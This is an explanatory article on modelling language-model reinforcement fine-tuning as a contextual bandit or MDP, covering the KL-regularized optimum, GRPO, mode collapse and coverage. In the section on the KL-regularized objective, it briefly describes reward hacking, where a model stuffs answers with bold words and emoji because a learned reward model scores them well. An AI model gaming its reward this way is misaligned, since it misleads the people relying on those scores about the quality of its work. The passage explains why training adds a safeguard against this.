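# Language model fine-tuning as a contextual bandit or contextual MDP over prompts

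## How a prompt becomes a context in a reinforcement learning problem

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. A reinforcement learning stage usually follows, in which the model generates responses to a collection of prompts, a scoring procedure assigns each response a number, and the training algorithm shifts the model's probabilities towards higher-scoring responses.

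Theory papers mostly describe this last stage as a contextual bandit, one of the simplest problems in reinforcement learning. In each round, the model receives a prompt, gives one response, and gets a reward, which ends the round. This simple setup makes theorems easier to prove, but it rests on assumptions about where prompts come from and what a response can affect. The theory's implications for prompts outside the training set depend heavily on whether those assumptions hold.

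Suppose a user asks an assistant, "A recipe for 4 people uses 300 g of rice. How much do I need for 10?" The right answer is 750 g.

### The model as a policy

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the software samples one, appends it, and repeats. Write x for the prompt and y = (y₁, …, y_T) for a response of T tokens. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities along the way:

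π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model fits that definition, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action.

Many different responses to the rice question reach the correct answer, 750 g. Some first work out 75 g per person, and others multiply 300 by 2.5. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on preserving rare correct responses during training, defines a prompt's success probability as the total probability of all correct responses to it. If the model answers the rice question correctly a quarter of the time, the success probability is 0.25, and training should raise it.

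### Two sources of reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from people's preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The researchers then used the rankings to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. The difference between two responses' scores is the estimated log odds that a labeler prefers the first to the second. A response that scores 1 point higher than another is predicted to be preferred about 73% of the time.

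Only the differences between scores are meaningful here. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit to the comparison data unchanged. And because labelers compare responses to one prompt at a time, the comparisons alone do not show whether a score of 3 on a recipe question is as good as a score of 3 on a poem.

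Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response. In the usual form for mathematics, given in *Knapsack RL* (2025), the response consists of reasoning steps followed by a final answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For the rice question, the program extracts the final quantity and compares it with 750 g. A response that reaches 750 g through muddled reasoning gets the same reward as one that reasons clearly. For code, the check can be a set of unit tests.

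Apart from the source of the reward, RLHF and RLVR have the same basic objective, as the side-by-side definitions in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) make plain. With D for the distribution of prompts and r(x, y) for the reward, training looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E_{x∼D} E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ]

which is an average over prompts of an average over responses. Most versions also subtract a KL penalty, a cost on moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning.

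An algorithm still has to turn rewards into changes in the model. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good outcome from an ordinary one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each against the rest:

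advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The algorithm raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. In the basic version, every token in a response receives the same advantage. If the model answers the rice question 64 times and gets it right 16 times, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 64 are right, or all 64 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Responses are compared only with other responses to the same prompt, so answers to a hard question are never compared with answers to an easy one.

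*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question for about 144,000 questions. It scored them with a learned reward model fitted to rule-based judgements of correctness, so the original GRPO run was not strictly RLVR. *F-GRPO* also samples a group of responses per prompt, but it is closer to RLVR because each response's reward depends only on whether it is correct.

Papers in this area also report Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k sampled attempts. If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability μ, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. A model with a success probability of 0.1 has about an 81% chance of solving the problem at least once in 16 attempts, so Pass@1 and Pass@16 can change separately. On two mathematics benchmarks, *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the majority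 answer among the samples but not Pass@k. This result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model in early 2024, but it suggests that training mostly shifted probability onto answers the model could already produce.

### Contextual bandits and contextual MDPs

A contextual bandit is a one-step decision problem with a set of contexts, a set of actions, a probability distribution over contexts and a reward function. In each round, the environment draws a context, the learner sees it and takes one action, and the learner then sees only the reward for that action. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's training in these terms. Their "bandit environment" presents a random user prompt, receives a response, returns a reward and ends the episode.

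Problems with more than one step need a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has states, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state after each action, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything needed to predict what comes next. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) defines a general process in which a learner observes a context, acts and receives a reward at each of H steps per episode. When H is 1, the process is a contextual bandit.

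A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs in which the context selects one member. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced the idea in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* with the example of a website and its visitors. A visitor's behaviour depends on age, location and device, which the website does not observe directly and has to infer from the visitor's actions. The context in this example is hidden and stays the same throughout the interaction.

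*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which deals with policies that face new situations without further training, gives the definition of a contextual MDP most useful for language models. It adds a context space C and a context distribution p(c) to an ordinary MDP. The environment draws c at the start of an episode, and the transition rule keeps c fixed until the episode ends. The context may affect the rewards, the transitions, the starting state and what the learner observes, and it may be visible or hidden.

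Kirk and colleagues' running example is Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels. A number called a seed determines each level, and the seed is the context. Under the standard protocol, a policy trains on 200 fixed seeds and is then tested on the full distribution of levels. Kirk and colleagues accordingly define separate sets of training and test contexts within one context space. They define the generalisation gap as average reward on the training contexts minus average reward on the test contexts. A policy that gets 90% of its training questions right and 70% of new ones has a gap of 20 points. A zero gap doesn't guarantee a good policy, since a policy that acts at random can also have one.

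The definition does not require training and test contexts to come from the same distribution. Kirk and colleagues say it is almost certainly impossible to prove learning guarantees from the contextual structure alone, because one can construct pathological cases in which the training contexts give no information about the test contexts. Calling a prompt a "context" therefore does not imply that training on the rice question helps with a question about flour. That claim needs further assumptions about the prompts, the reward or the model.

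### One action per response, or one action per token

Language model training is currently described either as an MDP, which divides a response into a series of decisions, or as a contextual bandit, which treats the whole response as one decision. *Poly-EPO* (2026) starts from the general MDP and then narrows it to a single-turn problem with one prompt, one response and one reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that treating the whole response as one decision is often more appropriate because the reward arrives only when the response is complete.

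The alternative makes every token an action. In the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out the correspondence. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The transition is deterministic, so all the randomness sits in the policy. Applied to the rice question, the two descriptions look like this:

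| Part of the problem | One action per response | One action per token | Rice question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The prompt x | The prompt x | The text of the question |
| State | The prompt, and nothing further | The prompt plus the tokens so far | The question, then the question plus "Each person needs…" |
| Action | The whole response y | The next token | A full worked answer, or the token "75" |
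| Transition | None | Append the token | "…needs" becomes "…needs 75" |
| Reward | r(x, y) | 0 until the last token, then r(x, y) | 1 if the final answer is 750 g |
| Steps per episode | 1 | T | 1, or the number of tokens in the answer |

In the token description, the prompt is both the context, because it stays in place throughout the episode, and the initial state, as in *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026). Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) explain why the two can coincide in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. If the learner's observations already contain everything that affects rewards and transitions, then the first observation must contain the relevant part of the context. The context then only determines where the episode starts, so generalising to a new context means generalising to a new initial state.

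Unlike Hallak's website, the assistant has access to the whole prompt. *Hista and Numca* (2026) includes the system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the user's message) in the state, along with the user's text and the tokens generated so far.

The two descriptions give every response the same probability, and the same reward as long as later rewards are not discounted. Textbook MDPs often discount rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a correct answer that ends at the hundredth token would receive about 0.37 of its full reward, so the token description would favour short answers, unlike the bandit description. *Hista and Numca* sets γ to 1, which Yang and colleagues describe as common practice.

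Researchers mix the bandit and MDP descriptions freely. Ouyang and colleagues called their environment a bandit but applied the KL penalty at each token. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant of GRPO with a reward at the end of every reasoning step, which a single-action description cannot represent, and it did better than the variant with one reward at the end. The bandit description also has an awkwardly large number of actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10¹⁸⁸ possible responses of 40 tokens, so no learner will try them all. *Rate or Fate?* handles this by grouping responses into correct and incorrect modes of reasoning and treating each mode as an action.

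### What the framing assumes

Four assumptions come with the standard bandit description.

- Prompts are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The version of GRPO in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) has this written into the algorithm, which samples each batch of prompts independently from a distribution f. Actual training draws from a finite list, and somebody chose the list. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning came from customers of OpenAI's interface, after removal of near-duplicates and filtering of personal information, which makes them a rough sample of real use at the time. The *DeepSeekMath* questions came from an existing fine-tuning set because they related to two benchmarks. It is hard to name a population that those questions are a random sample of.

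- Each episode contains one response. The user asks about rice, the assistant answers, and the episode ends. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that deterministic transitions break down once user replies and tool outputs enter the text, and work on such tasks goes back to a contextual MDP with many steps, as *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) does.

- The reward depends only on the prompt and the response. The rice question satisfies this, because 750 g follows from the text. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) writes the problem slightly differently, with a distribution over pairs of a problem and its reference answer, and a reward that compares the response with that reference. The two forms match only if the prompt settles the reference answer. Human preferences strain the assumption more: the labelers who supplied the InstructGPT training data agreed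 with each other 72.6% of the time, so a single score for each response has to stand in for people who would have scored it differently.

- A response has no effect on later prompts. In the general MDP that Liu and colleagues start from, the next state depends on the current state and action, which with prompts as states would make the next prompt depend on the last response. Their bandit objective has no such term. If the assistant says 3 kg, and the same person comes back an hour later to ask what to do with a very large pot of leftover rice, the formalism treats that question as a fresh draw from D.

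## The KL-regularized objective and its solution for each prompt

A policy that maximizes expected reward alone will exploit any flaw in the scoring. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give the example of a model that fills its answers with bold words and emoji because the learned reward model happens to score them well. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy π_ref:

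J_β(π) = E_{x∼D} [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average log ratio, taken over responses that the trained policy itself produces:

KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) = E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL divergence is zero when π matches the reference policy, and it grows as π moves probability onto responses that the reference rarely gives. The coefficient β is the penalty per unit of divergence. Zhao and colleagues, like many theorists, write it as 1/η.

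Suppose the reference model answers the rice question correctly a quarter of the time, and β is 0.5. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.25. A policy that gives only the reference model's correct responses, in their original proportions, gets a reward of 1 but has a divergence of log 4 ≈ 1.39, so it scores only 0.31. The best policy answers correctly about 71% of the time and scores 0.48.

### Deriving the optimum

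Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The task is to choose probabilities π(y) that sum to 1 and maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) writes out the standard calculation, which uses a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

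r(y) − β (log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for the logarithm gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + c, where c is the same for every response. Exponentiating, and choosing c so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The objective is strictly concave in π, so this is its only maximum.

There is a second route that needs no calculus. Take the divergence of an arbitrary policy π from π*, substitute the formula for π*, and rearrange. On one prompt, the result is

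J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this for any β above zero and any reward with an upper bound. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*. So β log Z(x) is the best possible score on the prompt, and a policy falls short of it by β times its divergence from π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity.

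If the reference gives a response zero probability, the optimum does too, whatever the response's reward. Adding a constant to every score on a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the optimum does not change. The optimum only compares scores for responses to the same prompt, so it does not matter that a reward model's scores for a recipe question and a poem are not comparable. The scale of the scores does matter, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

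### Each prompt has its own optimum

The objective is an average over prompts, and the probabilities π(·|x) appear only in the term for prompt x. If a policy can set its response probabilities freely on each prompt, maximizing the average therefore means maximizing each term separately. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) states the solution for any fixed prompt and any reward function.

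The prompt distribution D does not appear in the formula. The optimum for a prompt depends only on that prompt's own rewards and reference probabilities, whether the prompt makes up half the training data or a millionth of it. If D gives a prompt zero probability, the objective has no term for it. Suppose the rice question is in D and a similar question about flour is not. A policy that answers the rice question optimally attains the maximum whether it answers the flour question well or replies "3 kg" to it.

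Nobody trains such a policy, because a language model uses one set of parameters for every prompt, so its answers to different prompts can't be set independently. For a restricted family of policies, the identity above still holds on every prompt, so the best member of the family is the one with the smallest average divergence from π* under D. The weights in D now matter, because improving the policy on one prompt may make it worse on another. Any effect that training on questions about rice has on answers about flour comes through the shared parameters (a later section covers how) and through the reference policy, which already has some way of answering questions about flour.

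### How far the penalty lets a success rate rise

With a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest, the formula reduces to a rule about odds. Every correct response gains a factor exp(1/β) over every incorrect one, so if the reference succeeds with probability p₀, the optimal success rate p* satisfies

p*/(1 − p*) = exp(1/β) · p₀/(1 − p₀)

At β = 0.5 the factor is e² ≈ 7.4. A success rate of 0.1 rises to about 0.45, while a rate of 0.001 rises only to about 0.007.

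| Reference success rate | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.9996 |
| 0.001 | 0.0027 | 0.0073 | 0.96 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000027 | 0.0000074 | 0.022 |

Dymetman argues that a target success rate is easier to interpret than β and can replace it. However, a single β implies different targets for prompts on which the reference model has different success rates. Reaching a 50% success rate requires β ≈ 0.46 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, and β ≈ 0.14 if it succeeds 0.1% of the time.

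In practice, β can be far smaller than any value in the table. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as common. At that value, the odds of a correct response grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴³⁴, and the optimal policy is near-perfect on practically any prompt the reference policy could ever answer correctly. No training run reaches this optimum, so the formula gives little idea of what training will achieve. Progress is limited by whether the model samples a correct response often enough to learn from it, which depends on the reference policy's coverage.

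### The same optimum, token by token

The derivation treated the whole response as one action, while Ouyang and colleagues applied the KL penalty at each token. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its log ratio to the reference is a sum over tokens. Without discounting, the token penalties therefore add up to the response penalty, so every policy gets the same score either way and the optimum is the same.

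Solving the token problem directly still yields something extra. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, do this with what reinforcement learning calls Bellman equations, which relate the value of a state to the value of the state after it. Let V*(s) be the best achievable score from the partial text s onwards, with KL costs included. If token a turns s into s′, then

β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

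Summing these equations over a response cancels every intermediate value and leaves r(x, y) − V*(x). Since V*(x) equals β log Z(x), exponentiating recovers the whole-response formula. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) had already proved a version of the equivalence for an entropy bonus by working backwards from the last token. An entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.

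The cancellation depends on deterministic transitions. If a user's reply or a tool's output arrives partway through, the next value is an average over outcomes the policy doesn't control, and the terms no longer cancel. Applying the response formula to the whole exchange would also raise the probability of user replies that lead to higher reward, even though the policy doesn't choose those replies.

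The token equation adds a way to assign credit within a response. Suppose the first number in the answer to the rice question largely determines whether the answer is correct. The reference policy writes "75" with probability 0.3 and then finishes correctly 80% of the time. After any other number it finishes correctly about 1.4% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 25%. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy writes "75" with probability 0.71. A correct response that begins this way has a total β-weighted log ratio of 0.52, with 0.43 from the token "75" and 0.09 from everything after it. A response that starts with "75" and then goes wrong has the same +0.43 at that token, but the later tokens contribute −0.91. Basic GRPO would give all tokens within a response the same advantage.

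Rafailov and colleagues looked for this pattern in models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO rearranges the closed-form solution to write the reward as β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Because labelers compare responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, and the policy can be fitted to the preferences without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts, then inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The token log ratios changed mainly at these two errors. They acknowledge that this is a qualitative result from selected examples.

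They also tested whether searching for more probable text under the trained policy finds better summaries, as the theory implies. Searching with five candidate continuations instead of one raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell.

### The reference policy as a prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. On this reading, a correct answer at β = 0.5 has evidence of about 7.4 to 1 in its favour, which is too weak to make a response type with a prior probability of 0.001 likely.

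Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response or responses. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent this, because that objective has no term for how probability is spread. They also point out that methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that KL-regularized training succeeds because of the divergence.

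The more practical benefit of Korbak and colleagues' account is that it separates choosing the wrong target π* from failing to reach the right one in training. A developer can also approximate a target of this kind without training, by discarding unacceptable samples and drawing again. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account gives little guidance on choosing training settings. It also doesn't explain why the reward in one set of RLHF experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the initial model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the equivalence proof for whole trajectories of language model agents.

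### The mode-collapse argument

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the variety of the original model. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same closed form and conclude that the objective is by construction often non-diverse, even with unlimited computation and perfect optimization. Their main tool is the ratio between two responses at the optimum, where Z(x) cancels:

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

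Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. A reward model rarely gives two good poems exactly the same score, so with weak regularization the optimal policy puts nearly all of their combined probability on one of them.

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the optimal policy keeps the reference ratio at every β. Suppose the reference solves the rice question by working out 75 g per person nine times as often as it multiplies 300 by 2.5. Both methods are correct and earn the same reward, so the optimal policy also uses them in a nine-to-one ratio.

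GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that all responses above a quality threshold have equal probability at the optimum. Among these responses, they choose the one with the highest probability under the reference policy as an anchor. They replace the reward of each of the others with the anchor's reward plus β times the log of the ratio of the anchor's reference probability to that response's.

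The argument is sound, but it uses "collapse" for two different things. With unequal rewards, the optimum does concentrate. With equal rewards, it keeps the reference model's proportions among correct responses, and Dymetman shows that as β goes to zero it approaches the reference model with its incorrect responses filtered out. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward response has high probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, because it defines collapse differently and requires only that no response's probability fall to zero.

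Dymetman cites several reports of RLVR models whose Pass@k at large k fell below the base model's. The optimum also cannot explain this drop. With binary rewards, the optimal policy has higher odds of success than the reference on every training prompt, so its Pass@k is higher for every k. If Pass@k falls on the training prompts, training has not reached the optimum.

Dymetman explains this by arguing that real models can't represent the filtered distribution exactly, and that the objective then ranks the imperfect candidates badly. In his example, three of five possible outputs are correct. One candidate is right 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered reference, while the other is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The objective ranks the second candidate higher when β is below about 0.06. A toy experiment supports this explanation, which is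 plausible but still needs testing at scale.

Other explanations focus on the direction of the divergence. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) attributes the loss of diversity to the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ target), which gives a policy little penalty for putting almost no probability on parts of the target. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a penalty in the forward direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), preserved several styles of solution where the reverse penalty left one. GX-Chen and colleagues argue in reply that this intuition comes from simple families of distributions and may not hold for flexible ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the KL term only counteracts.

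The most direct test among these works is small, and its results fit the formula fairly well. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.3 and compared them with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On a planning task where the initial model's outputs were already varied (a diversity score of 0.91), the strongest penalty kept the score at 0.93 and reached a Pass@8 of 0.83, slightly above the 0.80 of the rehearsal method. On a mathematics task, the same penalty reached a Pass@8 of only 0.21, compared with 0.82 for rehearsal. This low score is expected if the initial model rarely solved the mathematics problems, because at β = 0.3 the optimal odds of success are only about 28 times the reference's.

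### Where training recipes depart from the formula

Several recent RLVR recipes omit the KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy. Dymetman cites 2025 papers by Liu et al. and Yu et al. that dropped it as too conservative for long reasoning. *Bellman Policy Optimization* states its objective as expected reward alone and penalizes each update only for its distance from the policy that generated the current batch.

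When β is zero and the reward is binary, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, whether it produces one correct response or many. The objective no longer determines a single policy, so the result depends on the starting point and the algorithm. If each whole response is treated as one action, an ideal update with step size η multiplies the probability of each response by exp(ηr) and renormalizes. After K such updates from π_ref, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(Kηr), which is the closed-form solution with β = 1/(Kη). For example, twenty updates at η = 0.1 give the same policy as a penalty of β = 0.5. Real gradient steps only approximate this update, but it suggests why the reference can still influence a policy trained without the penalty if training stops early. This is consistent with the remark in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that explicit KL penalties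 often changed little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence.

Not all recipes that keep the penalty use the reverse KL from the derivation. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the direction, normalization and estimator of the divergence vary across the literature. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated the forward KL by accident. The forward penalty has a different optimum, β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The two optima differ most sharply when successes are rare under the reference policy. At β = 0.5, a reference success rate of 0.1 rises to 0.59 with the forward penalty and 0.45 with the reverse, while a rate of 0.001 rises to about 0.50 with the forward penalty and 0.007 with the reverse.

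GRPO also changes the reward term, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Take one prompt with success rate p, a binary reward and a very large group. The mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so the advantage of a response is (r − p)/√(p(1−p)). The policy gradient averages this advantage times ∇log π(y|x). The average of (r − p)∇log π(y|x) is simply ∇p, which leaves

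GRPO gradient = ∇p / √(p(1−p)) = ∇ [ 2 arcsin(√p) ]

because the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1−p)). So GRPO climbs the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts, where the plain objective has the average of p. The derivation assumes that the policy being updated also generated the responses, and it leaves out clipping and adjustments for response length.

The new function also increases from p = 0 to p = 1, so without a KL term the best unrestricted policy still succeeds on every prompt. When prompts share parameters, GRPO weights them differently from the plain gradient, doubling the weight of a prompt at p = 0.5 and multiplying the weight of one at p = 0.001 by about 32.

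Adding a reverse KL penalty outside the normalization also moves the optimum. At β = 0.5, maximizing 2 arcsin(√p) minus the penalty raises a reference success rate of 0.001 to about 0.17, compared with 0.007 under the plain objective. A reference rate of 0.1 rises to 1. The closed-form solution can therefore be very inaccurate for GRPO even when the training recipe includes exactly the KL term that the theory assumes.

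Sampling a finite group of responses removes much of the extra weight on hard prompts. When all the responses in a group score the same, only the KL term, if there is one, moves the policy. For a prompt with success rate p, a group of G responses all score the same with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *Bellman Policy Optimization* samples 16 responses per prompt. At that size, about 19% of groups give no reward signal when the success rate is 0.1, and about 98% give none when it is 0.001.

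## How the reference policy's coverage sets the cost of learning

Theorists use the term "coverage" for how likely a model is to produce good responses. They measure it in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same model.

### Response coverage and best-of-N

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define response coverage as the expected number of attempts a model needs to produce an optimal response, averaged over prompts:

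C = E_{x∼D} [ 1 / π(optimal responses | x) ]

An optimal response has the highest reward available for its prompt. With a binary reward, that means a correct response. The best possible value of C is 1, and higher values are worse.

Suppose D contains two equally likely prompts, and the reference model succeeds on them with probability 0.5 and 0.01. It needs an average of 2 attempts for the first prompt and 100 for the second, so C is the average of these, 51. The average success rate is 0.255, and its reciprocal is only about 4, so the hard prompt affects C far more than it affects average accuracy.

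The simplest way to exploit coverage is best-of-N sampling, which requires no training. It draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. With a binary reward, its success rate is Pass@N, so it fails with probability (1 − p)^N on a prompt with success rate p. With N = 100, it practically never fails on the easy prompt and fails on the hard one with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the average failure rate is about 18%.

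Huang, Jiang and colleagues bound this failure rate by C/N, which is 0.51 here. The bound holds because (1 − p)^N ≤ e^{−Np} < 1/(Np), and averaging 1/(Np) over prompts gives C/N. The tighter inequality e^{−u} ≤ 1/(e·u) improves the bound to C/(eN), or 0.19. This is nearly exact here because the inequality is tightest at u = Np = 1, which holds for the hard prompt.

One very hard prompt can make C almost meaningless as a summary. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely prompts, 999 with a success rate of 0.5 and one with a success rate of one in a million. Then C is about 1,002, and the hard prompt contributes 1,000 of that. Using the bound C/N to guarantee a failure rate below 1% requires about 100,000 samples per prompt, but seven are enough. If the model could never answer the hard prompt, C would be infinite and best-of-seven would still succeed more than 99% of the time.

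Best-of-N always samples from the reference model, while reinforcement learning samples from a policy that changes during training. That policy's coverage can collapse, which is the subject of the next section.

### Comparing the reference with a target policy

Other measures compare the reference policy with a target policy π through the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the largest value of this ratio over all prompts and responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, average it over the target policy's own responses:

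C^π = E_{x∼D} E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = 1 + 2χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, defined as half the average of (ratio − 1)² under the reference policy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, instead use a coverage profile, Cov_N, which is the probability that a response from the target policy has a ratio of at least N.

These measures are easiest to compare when the target policy is the reference model with its incorrect responses filtered out. On a prompt where the reference model has success rate p, the target policy makes each correct response 1/p times as likely as the reference model does. The averaged ratio C^π then equals the response coverage C.

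| Quantity | Two prompts (0.5 and 0.01) | 999 prompts at 0.5, one at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ratio | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Averaged ratio, equal to C | 51 | about 1,002 |
| Coverage profile at N = 100 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Actual failure rate of best-of-100 | 0.18 | 0.001 |

The coverage profile handles the hopeless prompt best, because a prompt's probability under D limits how much it can add to the profile. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N with on the order of N samples falls short of the target policy by an amount of order Cov_N. In that sense, a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work.

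The KL-regularized optimum π* is often much easier for the reference to cover. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio of π* to the reference can't exceed exp(1/β). At β = 0.5, the reference covers π* well mainly because π* improves on it so little. On the hard prompt above, π* raises the success rate only from 0.01 to 0.07. At β = 0.001, the cap is so high that the reference model's success rates determine the ratio. A theorem that assumes good coverage of π* may therefore be assuming either a capable reference model or a strong KL penalty.

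### When the reward has to be estimated

So far we have assumed that the reward function is known. In RLHF it has to be learned from labelled responses, so coverage also limits how far the learned reward can be trusted.

Write Δ for the error of the estimated reward at a given prompt and response. If the labelled responses came from the reference policy, the average squared error is small under π_ref. The error that matters is the one under the trained policy π. Reweighting by the ratio and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

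E_π |Δ| = E_ref [ (π/π_ref) · |Δ| ] ≤ √( C^π · E_ref[Δ²] )

Suppose the reward estimate has a root mean squared error of 0.1 under the reference policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The average error is then at most 0.2 for a policy with C^π = 4, but the bound rises to 0.71 for one with C^π = 51, which guarantees very little. Training makes the problem worse because it raises the probability of responses with high estimated rewards, including those whose rewards are overestimated.

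Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference's, while the uncertainty grows with the ratio itself. If a policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely as the reference does, sampling that response adds about 6.9β to the KL penalty but 1,000β to a chi-squared penalty.

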